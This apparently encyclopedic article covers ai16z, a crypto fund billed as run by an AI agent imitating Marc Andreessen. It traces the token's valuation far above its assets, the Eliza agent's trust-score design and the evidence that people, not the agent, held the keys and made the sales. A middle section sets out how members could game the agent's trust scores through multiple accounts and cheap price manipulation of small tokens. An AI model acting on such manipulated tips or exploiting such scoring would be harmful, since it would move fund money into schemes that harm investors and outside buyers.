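# ai16z and the "AI Marc Andreessen" Investment Fund

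## The fund, its launch and Andreessen's response

ai16z was a crypto investment fund that the programmer Shaw Walters launched on 24 October 2024. An AI agent imitating the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was to run it. The name plays on a16z, the usual short form of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. The firm had no part in the fund and later objected to the name. The fund became famous because Andreessen noticed it within two days and posted about it, after which traders bid its token up to nearly $100 million while the fund itself owned about $1 million of assets. The token passed $2.5 billion in early January 2025 before it collapsed, and a lawsuit later turned partly on whether the AI had ever run the fund at all.

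### Tokens, wallets and funds

A token is a unit of ownership on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single company can rewrite it. ai16z used Solana, a blockchain whose currency is SOL. People keep tokens in a wallet, which they control with a private key, a long secret number used to sign transactions. Anyone with the key can spend what is in the wallet, and the blockchain cannot check whether the key's holder is a person.

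AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out through other software. Crypto appealed to people who build them in large part because it gives agents an easy way to hold money. Walters told Wilser (*Shaw Walters*, 2025) that it is hard to give an agent a PayPal account, but a programmer can instantly make it a wallet, or make ten thousand wallets for ten thousand agents.

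A memecoin is a token built around a joke or an internet character. It normally carries no claim on earnings or property, so its price depends on how many people want to hold it. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that pools money on a blockchain and gives its token holders a say, though sometimes a small one. ai16z was a DAO whose token traded like a memecoin, so its market capitalization could differ from its net asset value. Market capitalization is the token's price multiplied by the number of tokens. Net asset value is the market value of the fund's own holdings, its treasury. A fund with a million tokens trading at $2 has a market capitalization of $2 million, even if its treasury holds $100,000 and investors paid in less than $2 million.

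### How a daos.fun fund worked

Walters launched the fund on daos.fun, a Solana platform that a developer known as baoskee had opened about a month earlier. It let approved traders raise money from strangers and trade memecoins with it. Two explainers from the days after the launch, by Karen (2024), in *daos.fun*, and Azuma (2024), in *Analyzing daos.fun*, describe much the same procedure:

1. The creator set a target in SOL, an expiry date and a fee.
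2. The public had one week to contribute, and everyone paid the same price per token. If the raise failed, contributors could take their SOL back. Anyone who pulled out early lost 10%.
3. If the raise succeeded, contributors received their tokens and the creator took control of the SOL, free to buy whatever Solana tokens seemed promising.
4. The fund's own tokens then traded on an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices by formula instead of matching buyers with sellers. The price had no ceiling. Holders could sell only while the fund's market capitalization stood above the sum originally raised.
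5. At expiry, three months to a year later, the platform froze the fund's wallet and shared out the profits in SOL. Holders could destroy ("burn") their tokens in return for a share of whatever the fund owned.

If the market value fell to the amount raised, the limit on selling would stop holders from getting out until the fund expired. Some guides nonetheless presented the limit as a capped downside for investors.

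The other weak spot was the creator, who controlled the money and risked little more than a public reputation. According to Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun*, when baoskee stopped launching new funds in April 2026, he said that most users had only wanted to speculate, and that managers had sold their tokens after raising money or bought their own.

### The raise

ai16z's target was 420.69 SOL (both halves of the number are internet jokes), or about $74,000 at that week's exchange rate. Walters said in Bankless' *Dialogue with ai16z founder Shaw* that the raise sold out in 20 minutes and that he did not manage to buy any himself. The translated interview puts the target at 4,420 SOL, which must be a slip. Karen mentions a buyer who put in 20 SOL and received 47.54 million tokens, a stake worth $2.3 million when the whole supply was worth about $46 million. That is 5% of the total, which is about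 what 20 SOL would buy in a raise of 420.69. In a raise of 4,420 it would have bought less than half a percent.

In the first-week recap that ai16z published, the largest early holder, a supporter called Elijah, recounts that he had 80 SOL in his wallet, "just pressed buy" and found himself with 17% of the fund. He had spent about $14,000. He sent some tokens to Walters and another team member, who had none, and sold some to friends at a discount. Of the 16% he had left, he kept 5% and gave 11% to a locked fund for developers and creators, held in a wallet that needs several people's signatures. A shorter official version, ElizaOS (2024), describes him donating "11% of his holdings", which would have left him with about 14%. The longer recap shows that he gave away 11% of all the tokens in existence, worth over $5 million within days.

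The launch was fair in the sense that everyone paid the same price, but one person got a sixth of what was sold in a single purchase. The other holders were lucky that he gave most of it away.

Sources disagree about the fees. The recap says that an 8% carry, the manager's share of profits, would go toward buying DegenAI, the token of an earlier Walters agent called Degen Spartan AI. blocmates' *A beginner’s guide to daos.fun* also describes the fee as 8% of profits. But the recap's notes on a public audio talk of 27 October mention "1% management fee buys more DegenAI". These could be separate charges, since a management fee is normally charged on assets and a carry on gains, or one could be a mistake. SolanaFloor's *From Memecoins to Meme Hedge Funds* gives a third figure, a 50/50 split of profits between creator and investors at expiry, which is hard to reconcile with an 8% carry or with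 Karen's statement that creators set their own fees. The 8% figure has the best support because the project itself repeated it.

The fund was to expire after a year, on 24 October 2025. Some reports give 25 October, probably because the launch announcement went out on the evening of the 24th in California, when it was already the 25th in Europe and Asia.

### The precedent: Truth Terminal

Traders had a recent reason to care about an AI character linked to Andreessen. In the summer of 2024, he gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey had built and that had its own account on X. An anonymous developer later created a memecoin called GOAT around one of the bot's running jokes. People kept tagging the bot in posts about the coin, and the bot adopted it. By 22 October, two days before ai16z launched, Andreessen and Horowitz were discussing the coin's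 $300 million valuation in their podcast episode *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). The valuation later passed $900 million.

Andreessen's grant went to Truth Terminal, and someone else made the coin. Still, a trader would see Andreessen's attention, then an AI character, then a coin worth hundreds of millions. Walters credited Ayrey and Truth Terminal, telling Zhou in *15 Key Insights About AI Agents Revealed by ai16z Founders* that without them, "I don't think I would be here now."

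### What Walters wanted

Walters told baoskee over lunch that he wanted to make an AI version of a16z, and baoskee said to just call it ai16z, Walters recalled in *Exclusive interview with ai16z founder Shaw* (Weilin, 2024). They started work that afternoon.

Although the fund looked like a parody, Walters wrote on X the day after the launch, in a post that ForkLog reproduces, that the goal was "not to make an AI parody of Marc Andreessen" but to beat him at what he does best. On this view, a crude copy of Andreessen's online personality was easy to make, and only an agent that made more money than he did would count as a convincing version of him. Their results would have been hard to compare, because venture funds buy shares in young companies and commonly take a decade to pay out, while ai16z bought memecoins and had one year.

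In the recap Walters calls beating Andreessen the "stated goal" and gives another as the real one: "autonomous systems which everyone in their community can trust." Crypto runs heavily on tips from online personalities who may be selling what they recommend. An agent, the thinking went, would have no such motive, and if nobody else held its private key then nobody could run off with the money. (Whoever writes the agent's instructions can still have motives, of course.)

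Walters also told Weilin that only institutions like a16z can invest early in companies like Uber or OpenAI. In Coinspire's *Top Dialogue*, he added that ordinary people can invest only once such a company goes public, when much of the gain has already gone to others. He wanted crypto to move away from betting on individual tokens and become a way for communities to fund software and companies directly.

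The complaint is reasonable, but ai16z did little to address it in October 2024. Buyers of the token got an indirect stake in a small number of other tokens, with no shares in any startup.

Walters based this on a broader idea about work. "We're going to automate all of the jobs," he told Wilser in 2025. He argued that since rich people already live mostly off investments, the sensible future is one where "we're all investors, and nobody's a worker." On the *DCo Podcast* he predicted that "AIs are going to invest all of the money." He distrusted universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he expected politics to distort it. He preferred that communities earn income from what they own.

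The obvious problem is that people without savings will have nothing to invest if wages disappear. Walters's partial answer was to give tokens to people who contribute code, translations or other work to a project, but this leaves open what happens to everyone else.

### "GAUNTLET THROWN"

The agent's X account, @pmairca, differs by one letter from Andreessen's own, @pmarca, and its profile included the challenge to beat the real investor. Andreessen posted a screenshot of that profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN" at 23:06 UTC on 26 October, about two days after the launch. At 00:23 UTC on 27 October he posted a screenshot of the fund's avatar and wrote, "Hey, I have that T-shirt." These times come from the posts' identification numbers, which encode when each was made.

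Both posts are jokes, one about a dare and the other about a shirt. Neither recommends the token, says that Andreessen had bought any, mentions the firm, or offers a view on whether the agent could invest. The posts gave the fund an audience and showed that Andreessen did not mind it, at least at that point.

Many people read too much into Andreessen's responses. BlockBeats reported that the project had received his "support", putting the word in quotation marks. Karen's article confused Andreessen's account with the agent's, naming him as the fund's founder and quoting the agent's launch manifesto as his words. Walters and Andreessen had never met, as Walters told Zhou that December, though Andreessen followed several of Walters's accounts. Walters also said that Eddy Lazzarin, the technology chief of a16z's crypto arm, had been in the project's chat server since the first day. Asked whether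 he liked the agent, Lazzarin said he was just watching.

The token's price reacted fast, rising more than 2,000% in ten hours according to ForkLog. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) puts its peak value at $96.6 million. SolanaFloor gives $97.6 million and the project's own recap a rounder $90 million, differences one would expect when a price moves this quickly. The rush of visitors reportedly crashed the daos.fun website. By Sunday afternoon, 27 October, the token had lost nearly half its peak value, falling to about $50 million. The recap reported some 6,800 holders by the end of the first week.

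### Fifty dollars of token for one dollar of assets

When The Block reported, the fund held around $1 million of assets, while its tokens had a market value of $50 million. Someone who bought $1,000 of tokens at that valuation had a claim on about $20 of holdings. The treasury would have had to grow fifty-fold in a year, before any fees, for redemption at expiry to return the $1,000. The rule against selling below the original raise offered this buyer little protection, since the raise was $74,000, about 0.15% of $50 million.

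Even the $1 million valuation was unreliable. Most of it was DegenAI, Walters's other token, and according to the recap the fund "was sent a large amount" of it. The treasury's growth from $74,000 to $1 million within days therefore owed a lot to gifts, and is no evidence of good trading by anyone, human or AI. A large holder of a small memecoin also cannot sell its holding at the quoted price, because selling pushes the price down. Excitement about ai16z also helped DegenAI's price, which raised the value of ai16z's treasury.

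Comparisons with other funds on daos.fun suggest that much of ai16z's valuation came from attention, and that a famous name was worth far more than a fund's holdings. Kotopia had raised 4,207 SOL, ten times as much as ai16z, and had spent hardly any of it. Its tokens were worth roughly $810,000, a little more than the money in its wallet. Azuma found that ai16z was valued at $47 million, nearly 60 times its holdings of about $800,000. Sequoai, a fund named after another famous venture firm, was valued at $378,000, about 33 times its holdings of $11,509.

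A premium over net asset value can be rational, since investors may pay extra for a manager they expect to do well. Some buyers were probably betting on Walters's open-source agent software as much as on the treasury. But in that case the price depended almost entirely on what the agent would do later. Walters more or less conceded this to Zhou in December, saying that ai16z had started as a meme and that his biggest challenge was to bring the product's value into line with the token's.

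The project's promises about the fund's autonomy were inconsistent. The launch manifesto, ElizaOS's *Introducing ai16z* (2024), signed "Marc AIndreessen", says the fund would have "a high degree of autonomy" from its early stages, but a few paragraphs later calls full autonomy an incremental path. The project's FAQ, which The Block quoted, said more plainly that AI Marc would be able to trade on its own "in the near future". It would act on advice from token holders, weighted by how many tokens they held and how good their earlier tips had been.

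## How members' advice was meant to become trades

AI Marc was going to take investment tips from people and work out which ones to act on. In a podcast conversation that Decentralised.co summarized, Walters argued that language models make poor investors because they struggle with data that changes over time, such as prices. He thought they might do much better at keeping track of whose advice had been good. "How do we know who the best trader is?" he asked on the *DCo Podcast*. He said the most successful traders are often the ones with inside knowledge. Copying them is hard because promoters may buy a token from a public wallet while selling it from wallets that nobody tracks.

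His answer was the weighting by past results that the project's FAQ had promised. The project called it the marketplace of trust.

### Eliza

AI Marc ran on Eliza, open-source software Walters had created for building AI agents. The whole project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025. Eliza passes incoming messages to a language model along with instructions and background, then carries out the action the model selects. According to ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), the notes on a public audio talk, it could already post on X, reply to people, search for topics and write something new every few hours, with humans stepping in only to fix occasional problems.

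An agent's personality comes from its character file. ai16z's *Character Files* lists the file's parts as a name, a biography, "lore", knowledge, sample messages and posts, favourite topics, adjectives and style rules. Eliza shuffles the biographical statements so that the agent's replies vary. AI Marc and Degen Spartan AI shared the same code, and much of the difference between them came from their character files.

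For AI Marc, the project gathered material by and about Andreessen. ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson* links to his essay *Why Software Is Eating the World*, his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and a list of 25 books he recommends. The October notes mention training a model on his writings. ElizaOS's *Character Files* describes an easier method, using Eliza's tools to turn a folder of documents into knowledge for a character without any training. Either method could make the agent sound like Andreessen, but wouldn't help it much in choosing memecoins, since he had not written about how to choose them.

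The agent also needed tools to trade. In the October talk, Walters listed wallet balances, token prices, market data and a swap action, a function that exchanges one token for another. He wrote some of the code during the talk. The swaps would go through Jupiter, a Solana service that looks for the best price across several exchanges.

### One tip, step by step

A member who wants AI Marc to buy a token first needs enough ai16z tokens to enter the chat channel where the agent takes pitches. ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* repeats this condition but also says everyone who interacts with the agents will get a trust score, so the project may have planned to rate outsiders too. The same page lists the fund's investment area as "Memes, for now."

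The member posts the token's contract address, which distinguishes it from other tokens with the same name, and states a level of confidence. Under the rules in ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), a failed tip harms the member little if it was given with low confidence, but seriously if it was given with high confidence.

The system then records an imaginary purchase at the current price and later an imaginary sale. The record includes both prices, the profit or loss, and whether the token crashed. From many such records the system computes a trust score between 0 and 100. ElizaOS's *Trust Engine* gives the formula:

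score = 100 × (0.30 × success rate + 0.20 × performance + 0.20 × consistency + 0.15 × (1 − risk) + 0.15 × recency)

Success rate is the share of a member's tips that succeed. Performance is the average result of the recommended tokens, normalized to a common scale. Recency falls the longer a member has been inactive. ElizaOS does not explain how to calculate consistency or risk, or how much a token must gain for its tip to count as a success. The last omission matters a great deal with memecoins, because a token can triple on Monday and be worthless by Friday, so whether the tip succeeded depends on when the imaginary sale takes place.

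Take a member with 12 successes in 20 tips, a performance of 0.5, consistency of 0.7, risk of 0.4 and recency of 0.9:

| Term | Value | Maximum points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12/20 = 0.6 | 30 | 18 |
| Performance | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Consistency | 0.7 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 − risk | 0.6 | 15 | 9 |
| Recency | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Trust score | | 100 | 64.5 |

The score and data on the token help set the largest position the agent may take. The score then helps determine how much of that limit the agent uses. If the resulting amount is above zero, the agent swaps SOL for the token. It sells if the price crashes, trading volume looks suspicious, or the loss passes a threshold.

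A separate check applies to every token, whoever recommends it. It rejects any token flagged for a scam, a sudden crash, suspicious volume or a rug pull, in which a token's creators run off with the money behind it. It also requires at least $1,000 of liquidity, meaning money available to trade against, and a validation score above 0.5. ElizaOS lists three more requirements that the sample code never tests: at least 100 holders, no holder with more than 20% of the supply, and $500 of daily trading. Several of the flags are of limited use to a buyer, since nobody can be sure that a token is a rug pull until its creators have taken the money.

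All of this comes from documentation, which shows the design but not what ran. In places the sample code could not have run as printed. The function that makes a trade passes a token's address where the next function expects a full set of market data, and it never calls the check that rejects bad tokens. The documentation also leaves out the function that turns a score into a purchase, so there is no way to tell how many dollars would have been spent on a score of 64.5. The developers did write some code for the system. ElizaOS's *Oct28* (2024), a weekly summary of the project's work, records a database for trust scores on 28 October and improvements to the order book, the running list of tips, on 1 November.

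### Gaming the score

The formula treats 12 successes in 20 tips the same as 120 in 200. Someone guessing with a 50% chance of success would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter of the time, so the shorter record is weak evidence of skill. A member with a single lucky tip has a success rate of 100% and, with the other inputs from the example, would score 76.5, well above the member with 20 tips. (A member with no tips has no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.) A common remedy is to adjust the success rates of members with few tips toward the average until more results come in.

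Anyone with several accounts can exploit this flaw. If a person runs 32 accounts and each makes five coin-flip guesses, on average one will get all five right, and the owner can drop the rest. ai16z's *Trust Engine System*, an earlier version of the documentation, proposes checking members' Telegram accounts and wallets against each other and limiting how many tips each member may give in a period. The limit would stop one account from flooding the system, but it wouldn't stop 32 accounts from giving five tips each. The token threshold for access is probably the better defence, since every account would need its own stake.

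Half of the 100 points come from consistency, risk and recency. A member with no successful tips and a performance of zero would still score 36.5 if the other values in the example stayed the same. Up to 15 points depend on recent activity, which also gives members a reason to keep tipping when they have nothing good to recommend.

A member could also build up a good record in order to abuse it. Going from 18 successes in 20 tips to 18 in 21 lowers the success term by only 1.3 points, even if the last tip was a scam that the member set up. The earlier documentation lists heavy penalties: −1.0 for a rug pull, −0.8 for a scam, −0.4 for a rapid crash and −0.2 for suspicious activity. These might enter the later formula through the risk term, but that term can subtract at most 15 points. The member's stated confidence might also enter through the risk term, as it has no term of its own, despite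 what ai16z told members in October.

The formula also omits token holdings, although the project had said at launch that they would count alongside past tips. The manifesto presented this as a protection against malicious members. Members later discussed basing scores on how long people held their tokens, but by 8 November, speakers in ai16z's *Memes, AI Agents, and DAOs (November 8, 2024)* (2024) wanted to measure performance "rather than token holdings". The project seems to have dropped its original plan and kept holdings only as the condition for access.

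That was probably the right choice. Large holders lose money when the fund does, which is the argument for counting holdings, but their share of a loss can be small next to what they stand to gain. Suppose a member with 1% of ai16z gets the fund to spend $10,000 on a worthless token that the member owns. The member's share of the loss is $100, and the fund's purchase gives the member a chance to sell at a high price.

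Dropping holdings from the formula does not solve this problem, because recommenders can still move the prices that determine their scores. This is cheap to do with small tokens. If a token just meets the $1,000 minimum, with $500 of SOL and $500 of the token in a standard automated market maker, a $100 purchase raises its price by 44%, ignoring fees. A member could recommend the token, buy $100 of it, wait for the system to record a success, and then sell. If AI Marc trades with real money, its own purchase also raises the price, which makes the tip look better and lets the recommender sell to the fund.

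ElizaOS's page on AI Marc lists gaming, collusion and unequal information as risks, and diversity, reputation staking, anomaly detection, moderation and auditing as remedies. It doesn't explain how any of these remedies would work, though reputation staking presumably means that members risk their standing with each tip. The page is specific only about a public leaderboard, which shows names and trust scores but not wallets, "to avoid perverse incentives". But hiding wallets also makes it harder for other members to notice when someone recommends something they own.

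The earlier documentation gives more specific tests for price manipulation. The system would flag any token whose price rises more than 100% in a day or whose daily trading volume exceeds its market capitalization. A 44% rise would not trigger the first test, and $100 of trading would usually not trigger the second. ai16z listed pattern recognition for fraud, the tool most likely to catch coordinated groups, as a future enhancement.

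In December 2024, Eliza Labs, the company behind the project, gave Stanford University more than $250,000 for research that included trust mechanisms for AI agents, according to Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project*. The marketplace of trust was not yet open to the public.

### The route to autonomy

Walters presented a three-phase plan on 27 October. The team would first test the technology, then run a virtual order book with paper trading (recording imaginary trades at real prices), and finally let AI Marc trade real assets, starting with simple swaps. ai16z reported that the agent had made one swap from a test wallet by 8 November. In the January 2025 project chat, a user who asked a question was told there was no timeframe for the agent to start trading, according to a summary by ElizaOS (2025).

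Paper trading was a sensible middle step because it would produce trust scores before any money was at risk. But imaginary purchases do not move prices. In the $1,000 market above, a $500 paper trade would go through at the quoted price, while a real $500 purchase would cost twice that price per token on average. Paper results for small tokens would therefore look much better than anything the fund could achieve. Members also have less reason to cheat while no money is at stake, so good behavior during paper trading would be little evidence of how they would behave later.

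The next problem was who would hold the private key. In October 2024 the agents ran on test servers and developers' own machines, where developers could access the key. The plan was to move the agents into a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a sealed area inside a processor. Chainlink's *What Is a Trusted Execution Environment (TEE)?* explains that even the system's administrator cannot read or alter its contents. AI Marc's key would be created there so that no person would ever see it.

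Outsiders would still need evidence that this had happened. ElizaOS's *Eliza in TEE* describes a setup in which each wallet key comes with an attestation, a proof that the key originated inside the sealed hardware. ElizaOS's *TEE Integration* says a TEE can also prove that the code running in it is the published code. It says the feature is optional and that most agents do not need it, but a fund that promises nobody can steal the money does need it.

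A TEE would have protected against theft by the developers, but it would not have made AI Marc a better investor. The formula it followed could still be flawed, and members could still give it bad tips. A TEE also protects only what runs inside it. The project was using Together, an outside marketplace for AI models, and if the model that chose the trades ran on another company's servers, that company could in principle change its output.

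The last part of the plan was futarchy, a form of government by prediction market that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In a futarchy, people first agree on a measure of success. For each proposal, they then trade on what that measure will be if the proposal passes and if it fails. The proposal passes if traders expect a better result with it than without it. ai16z wanted AI Marc to take part in such a market within the DAO, so that humans could influence its decisions without fully controlling them.

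The October notes do not specify a measure. The token's price, the obvious choice, would be a poor guide to investment skill because the fund's tokens were worth fifty times its assets. With that measure, traders would have good reason to approve whatever drew the most attention.

Someone also asked on 27 October what ethical guidelines the project followed. According to ai16z's summary, Walters rejected traditional corporate frameworks for AI ethics. He preferred several competing approaches, with communities setting their own standards, and put practical usefulness ahead of theory. He also stressed transparency and open source code.

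Competition between standards can work when people can compare the options and leave the bad ones. Open code makes comparing easier, and ai16z's members could sell their tokens if they disliked how the agent behaved. But an agent that trades memecoins also affects people outside its community, such as a stranger who buys a token because AI Marc's purchase has just pushed up its price. That person has no say in the community's standards and may not know they exist.

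## What the agent did and what people did

AI Marc posted on X mostly by itself, but it did much less investing than the project advertised. The fund got most of its tokens as gifts, fixed rules governed some of the sales, and people could move the treasury's assets. No public record shows AI Marc choosing an investment and buying it with the fund's money.

The fund's listing on daos.fun called it an "AI VC fund, fully managed by Marc AIndreessen", as quoted in Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated*, published within days of the launch. By January 2025, the project's website had the headline "Autonomous Investing by AI Agents". Under it, ElizaOS wrote that agents "execute precise trade strategies" with the DAO's assets, but further down the page it listed the "autonomous investor" among the products the team was still working on.

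The project was more candid in ElizaOS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, online in December 2024, which calls AI Marc the "shot caller" but presents agents that can operate autonomously and securely as an eventual goal. A buyer who read only the daos.fun listing would have thought AI Marc was already autonomous. Protos found several people who thought so, including one who wrote, "First AI agent running a fund by itself."

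### Posting on X

The best evidence that AI Marc wrote its own posts is the project's October 2024 account, in which people stepped in only to fix problems. This is easy to believe because posting was what Eliza did best. By January 2025, many outside developers were running bots on the same code. In chat summaries by ElizaOS (2025), they complained of agents that replied to too many people or posted raw code, so those agents were clearly posting without anyone checking each message.

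A person could still have written some of AI Marc's posts, and outsiders had no way to check. Elijah, the fund's largest early holder, recalled in ai16z's first-week recap that the posts of Degen Spartan AI, Walters's other agent, had seemed "too 'human-like' to be real". He assumed he had been scammed, but changed his mind after an hour-long call in which Walters explained what he was building. Human partners ran the DAO's separate X account, @ai16zdao.

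ClaimDepot's *ai16z class action alleges founders faked AI agent, misled investors* summarizes a 2026 lawsuit that cites Protos as reporting that humans operated the agent. Protos was writing about trades and private keys, and did not discuss who wrote AI Marc's posts.

### Choosing investments

The treasury's first $1 million had come mostly from a gift of DegenAI, and more gifts followed as Eliza became popular. The project asked developers who launched a token for an Eliza agent to donate 10% of the supply to the DAO, though it also accepted smaller shares. These donations, which the project called tributes, were voluntary. In January, one member worried that developers were copying the software without hearing of the custom. Even the makers of an unofficial coin named after AI Marc's X account had sent the DAO 4.2% of it during the first week.

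Decentralised.co's *From Mixing Music to Teaching Computers to Trade* says the DAO managed $21 million by 10 December and describes the treasury as "managed by AI". Other reports from that month contradict that description. Decrypt reported that AI Marc had not bought anything, although the treasury held over $10 million, and Blockworks wrote on 16 December that the assets "are set to be traded" by the bot. The $21 million and $10 million figures could both be correct, since small tokens can double in price within days.

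Like the first $1 million, this growth came from gifts and is almost no evidence of skill. The gifts could also look far more valuable than they were. A developer who creates a billion tokens at almost no cost can donate 100 million of them. If the last trade was at one cent, the treasury gains $1 million on paper, even if buyers would spend only a few thousand dollars on the token.

The FAQ said AI Marc would choose investments by gathering information in a private group on Discord, the chat service the project used, and would invest in a member's project "if you make a convincing argument." The agents were also going to publish their reasoning and confidence before each trade. That would have been a good test, because anyone could have compared the stated reasons with what happened next. There is no sign that AI Marc published such an analysis and then made the purchase.

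### Executing trades

On 8 November 2024, ai16z announced AI Marc's first known trade, a token swap from a test wallet. In the announcement, ai16z did not give the amount, name the tokens or explain who picked them. The swap showed that the software could send a transaction to the blockchain, but a developer could have specified exactly what to exchange.

The most detailed description of real trading is on ElizaOS's page about AI Marc, under the heading "Liquidation Phase". It gives these rules for selling the fund's tokens:

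- If a token's trading volume over the past 24 hours is below $500,000, sell at random, at most $500 at a time and at least five hours apart.
- If the volume is above $500,000, wait for someone to buy the token, then sell an amount equal to a random 20–40% of that purchase.
- Spend 70% of the profits on ai16z tokens.

Suppose a stranger spends 1 SOL on a donated token that trades $600,000 a day. The program draws a random percentage, say 30%, and sells 0.3 SOL worth of the fund's holding. ElizaOS does not define "profits", but the token cost the fund nothing, so the whole 0.3 SOL could count as profit. In that case, 0.21 SOL goes into ai16z and 0.09 SOL is left over. Other draws would put between 0.14 and 0.28 SOL into ai16z.

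The program sets the size of the sale using the daily volume, the size of the stranger's purchase and a random percentage. It would sell the same amount whether the token belonged to a promising startup or an obvious scam. The calculation doesn't require trust scores, Andreessen's essays or a language model. Whoever wrote the rules made the investment decisions in advance, and a few lines of ordinary code could carry them out.

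The rules make some sense as a way to sell without crashing the price. Small sales at unpredictable times are hard for other traders to exploit, and selling into purchases means there is always a buyer. But around the $500,000 volume threshold, a small change in volume could speed up selling at least twentyfold, with no change in the project behind the token. Below the threshold, the fund can sell about $2,400 of a token per day, so a $1 million holding would take more than 400 days to sell, longer than the fund's planned life. Just above it, if half the trading consists of purchases, the fund would sell $50,000 to $100,000 a day.

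Buying ai16z with the proceeds is even harder to defend as an investment. In December the token's market capitalization was about $800 million, 38 times the treasury, so each dollar spent on ai16z bought a claim on less than three cents of assets. The purchases would help support the token's price, which current holders presumably liked, but a manager trying to increase the assets behind each token would have avoided them.

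ElizaOS reports that the fund had bought "over 200k ai16z tokens so far", which seems to contradict Decrypt. The page is undated, but it links to an X post whose ID dates it to 28 November 2024, so at least part of the page was written after that. The purchases may have begun after Decrypt's report, or Decrypt may have meant only investments chosen by AI Marc and not counted a program buying the fund's own token. In either case, AI Marc had not picked an investment. The sums were also small. 200,000 tokens would have cost about $160,000 at the mid-December price, or about $400,000 in early January, when the token was near its peak.

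Even people close to the project were unclear about what was running. On 3 January 2025, the Discord helper who could give no timeframe for AI Marc's trading also told a user that the fund's two agents "trade their portfolio", perhaps thinking of the selling rules. The same day, a team member called jin told partners that major promotion would wait until the autonomous traders worked.

A week later, according to a chat summary by ElizaOS (2025), jin wrote that the sister agent, DegenAI, "is trading now", but he gave few details. Members asked for an official announcement, and one suggested recording the time, asset, wallet and market value of every trade so that people could calculate the agent's profits. Such a record would have settled much of the argument about both agents.

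Trading work continued long afterwards in the sister agent, by then called Spartan. In ElizaOS's *Community Updates and Technical Discussions* (February 2026), its lead developer describes it as a wallet that combines trading bots with a language model. Holders of DegenAI could use the open-source trader. Spartan is a tool for members, and its existence is not evidence that AI Marc ever managed the fund. Neither agent appears to have published a record of live trades based on its own judgement, and no results from the planned paper trading have surfaced.

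### Controlling the wallets

Protos wrote that a human controlled the private keys, and that on daos.fun "humans trade meme coins with users' funds". But the article confuses ai16z's market capitalization with its assets, reporting that the fund's "assets" had fallen to $37 million when the treasury held about $1 million. It also identifies no trade that a person made for ai16z and offers no evidence from the wallets.

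It was still almost certainly right about the keys, since daos.fun gave creators control of the money and there is no evidence that the team ever moved the treasury's keys into the planned sealed hardware. In January 2025 an interviewer pointed out to Walters that people had to trust developers about where agents ran and which models they used. According to Coinspire, Walters agreed that someone should solve this problem and predicted that within five years anyone would be able to look such things up.

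Events that month confirmed that people were in charge. On 10 January a user reported mistakenly sending tokens to the "DAO creator wallet" instead of the wallet for the fund's assets. By then the tokens had been exchanged for SOL, and jin had to investigate. It is unclear from ElizaOS's summary whether a person or a program made the exchange.

It is clearer that people decided what to sell at the end of the month, and why. Walters sold tokens that other projects had donated, according to a summary for 30 January (ElizaOS, 2025). He called this an emergency measure to protect the ai16z token and pay for development, which cost $3 million to $4 million a year. He argued that the tokens were donations and that the DAO should be free to sell them. The team had filtered the tokens before selling, according to a summary of the previous day's chat (ElizaOS, 2025).

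Some details are uncertain because the summaries appear to be machine-written. In one channel's summary, Walters sells DegenAI, while in another's he buys it back with the proceeds from selling less important tokens. In both, he defends the trades as his own decisions, and nobody suggests that AI Marc ordered them.

Donors were angry and some members were surprised. If the selling rules had been running since December, either few people knew about them or Walters had sold outside them. According to ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025), the project had no clear rules on when it could sell donated tokens or whether it had to tell the donors first. After the protests, Walters cancelled a proposal to sell partners' tokens. Members had some influence because they could complain to a person who could stop the sales. An autonomous agent with sole control of its key would have been much harder to stop,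 which is a drawback of the design the project was promising.

Token holders had little formal control at this stage. The December FAQ describes ai16z as a governance token but adds that the daos.fun team was still building an interface for votes. The project said that Walters could not create new ai16z tokens on his own. That would have protected holders from dilution, but it did not limit his use of the treasury.

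*ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) quotes an August 2026 post in which Walters wrote, "I had $25m in my wallet." This could be read as an admission that he had personally held the fund's money, and the figure matches the "$25m+" that the project's website gave for the treasury in January 2025. But Walters was arguing that he could have sold and chose not to, so he may well have meant his own tokens. The January sales are much better evidence of who was in control.

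### Walters on AI traders

On 6 January 2025, four days after the token's peak, an interviewer asked Walters whether agents like AI Marc would start managing their own funds that year. Walters answered that language models were not suited to direct trading, according to the translation Coinspire published. He said that giving a model past prices and asking it when to buy would not solve the problem. An agent could certainly buy and sell tokens automatically, he said, but it might not make money.

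Walters thought models were more useful for turning messy text into data, for example by extracting the tips from a group chat, than for making predictions from prices. In small markets, he argued, a celebrity sharing a token's address could matter more than anything an algorithm predicted that way. This was his argument for the marketplace of trust, which a team was still studying. He said that a few people had turned out to be very good at recommending tokens, but he gave no figures.

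He said some AI systems had a trading success rate of about 41%, which he called quite good. Whether that rate is profitable depends on the size of the gains and losses. At 41%, the average gain has to be about 1.44 times the average loss to break even before fees. Memecoins can produce gains that large, so a 41% success rate might mean excellent returns or ruinous losses.

He doubted a company's claim that it could predict prices with 70% accuracy. If he could do that, he said, he would not be talking about it and would "just print infinite money." The same doubt applies to any fund that sells tokens to the public by promising that its AI will beat the market.

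Later in 2025, after prices had fallen, Deshpande called Walters's view a "reality check" for anyone counting on a trading bot to save their portfolio, in *AI Traders, Swarms, and Surviving the Bear Market with Shaw*. Walters was talking about the models of that time, and ai16z never published trading results that could have tested the claim. In October 2025, when the fund was originally due to pay out, Walters advised against giving an agent money and expecting it to make more.

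## The token's rise, the name dispute and the collapse

Between November 2024 and January 2025, ai16z's token rose on news about the project's software, its plans and its famous namesake. None of the fund's trades is known to have moved the price much. On 18 November the token jumped about 50% after Eddy Lazzarin, the chief technology officer of a16z's crypto arm, replied to Walters on X. Lazzarin had been in the project's chat server since October, so his reply was weak evidence that the firm had taken any new interest.

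### From a quarrel to a peak

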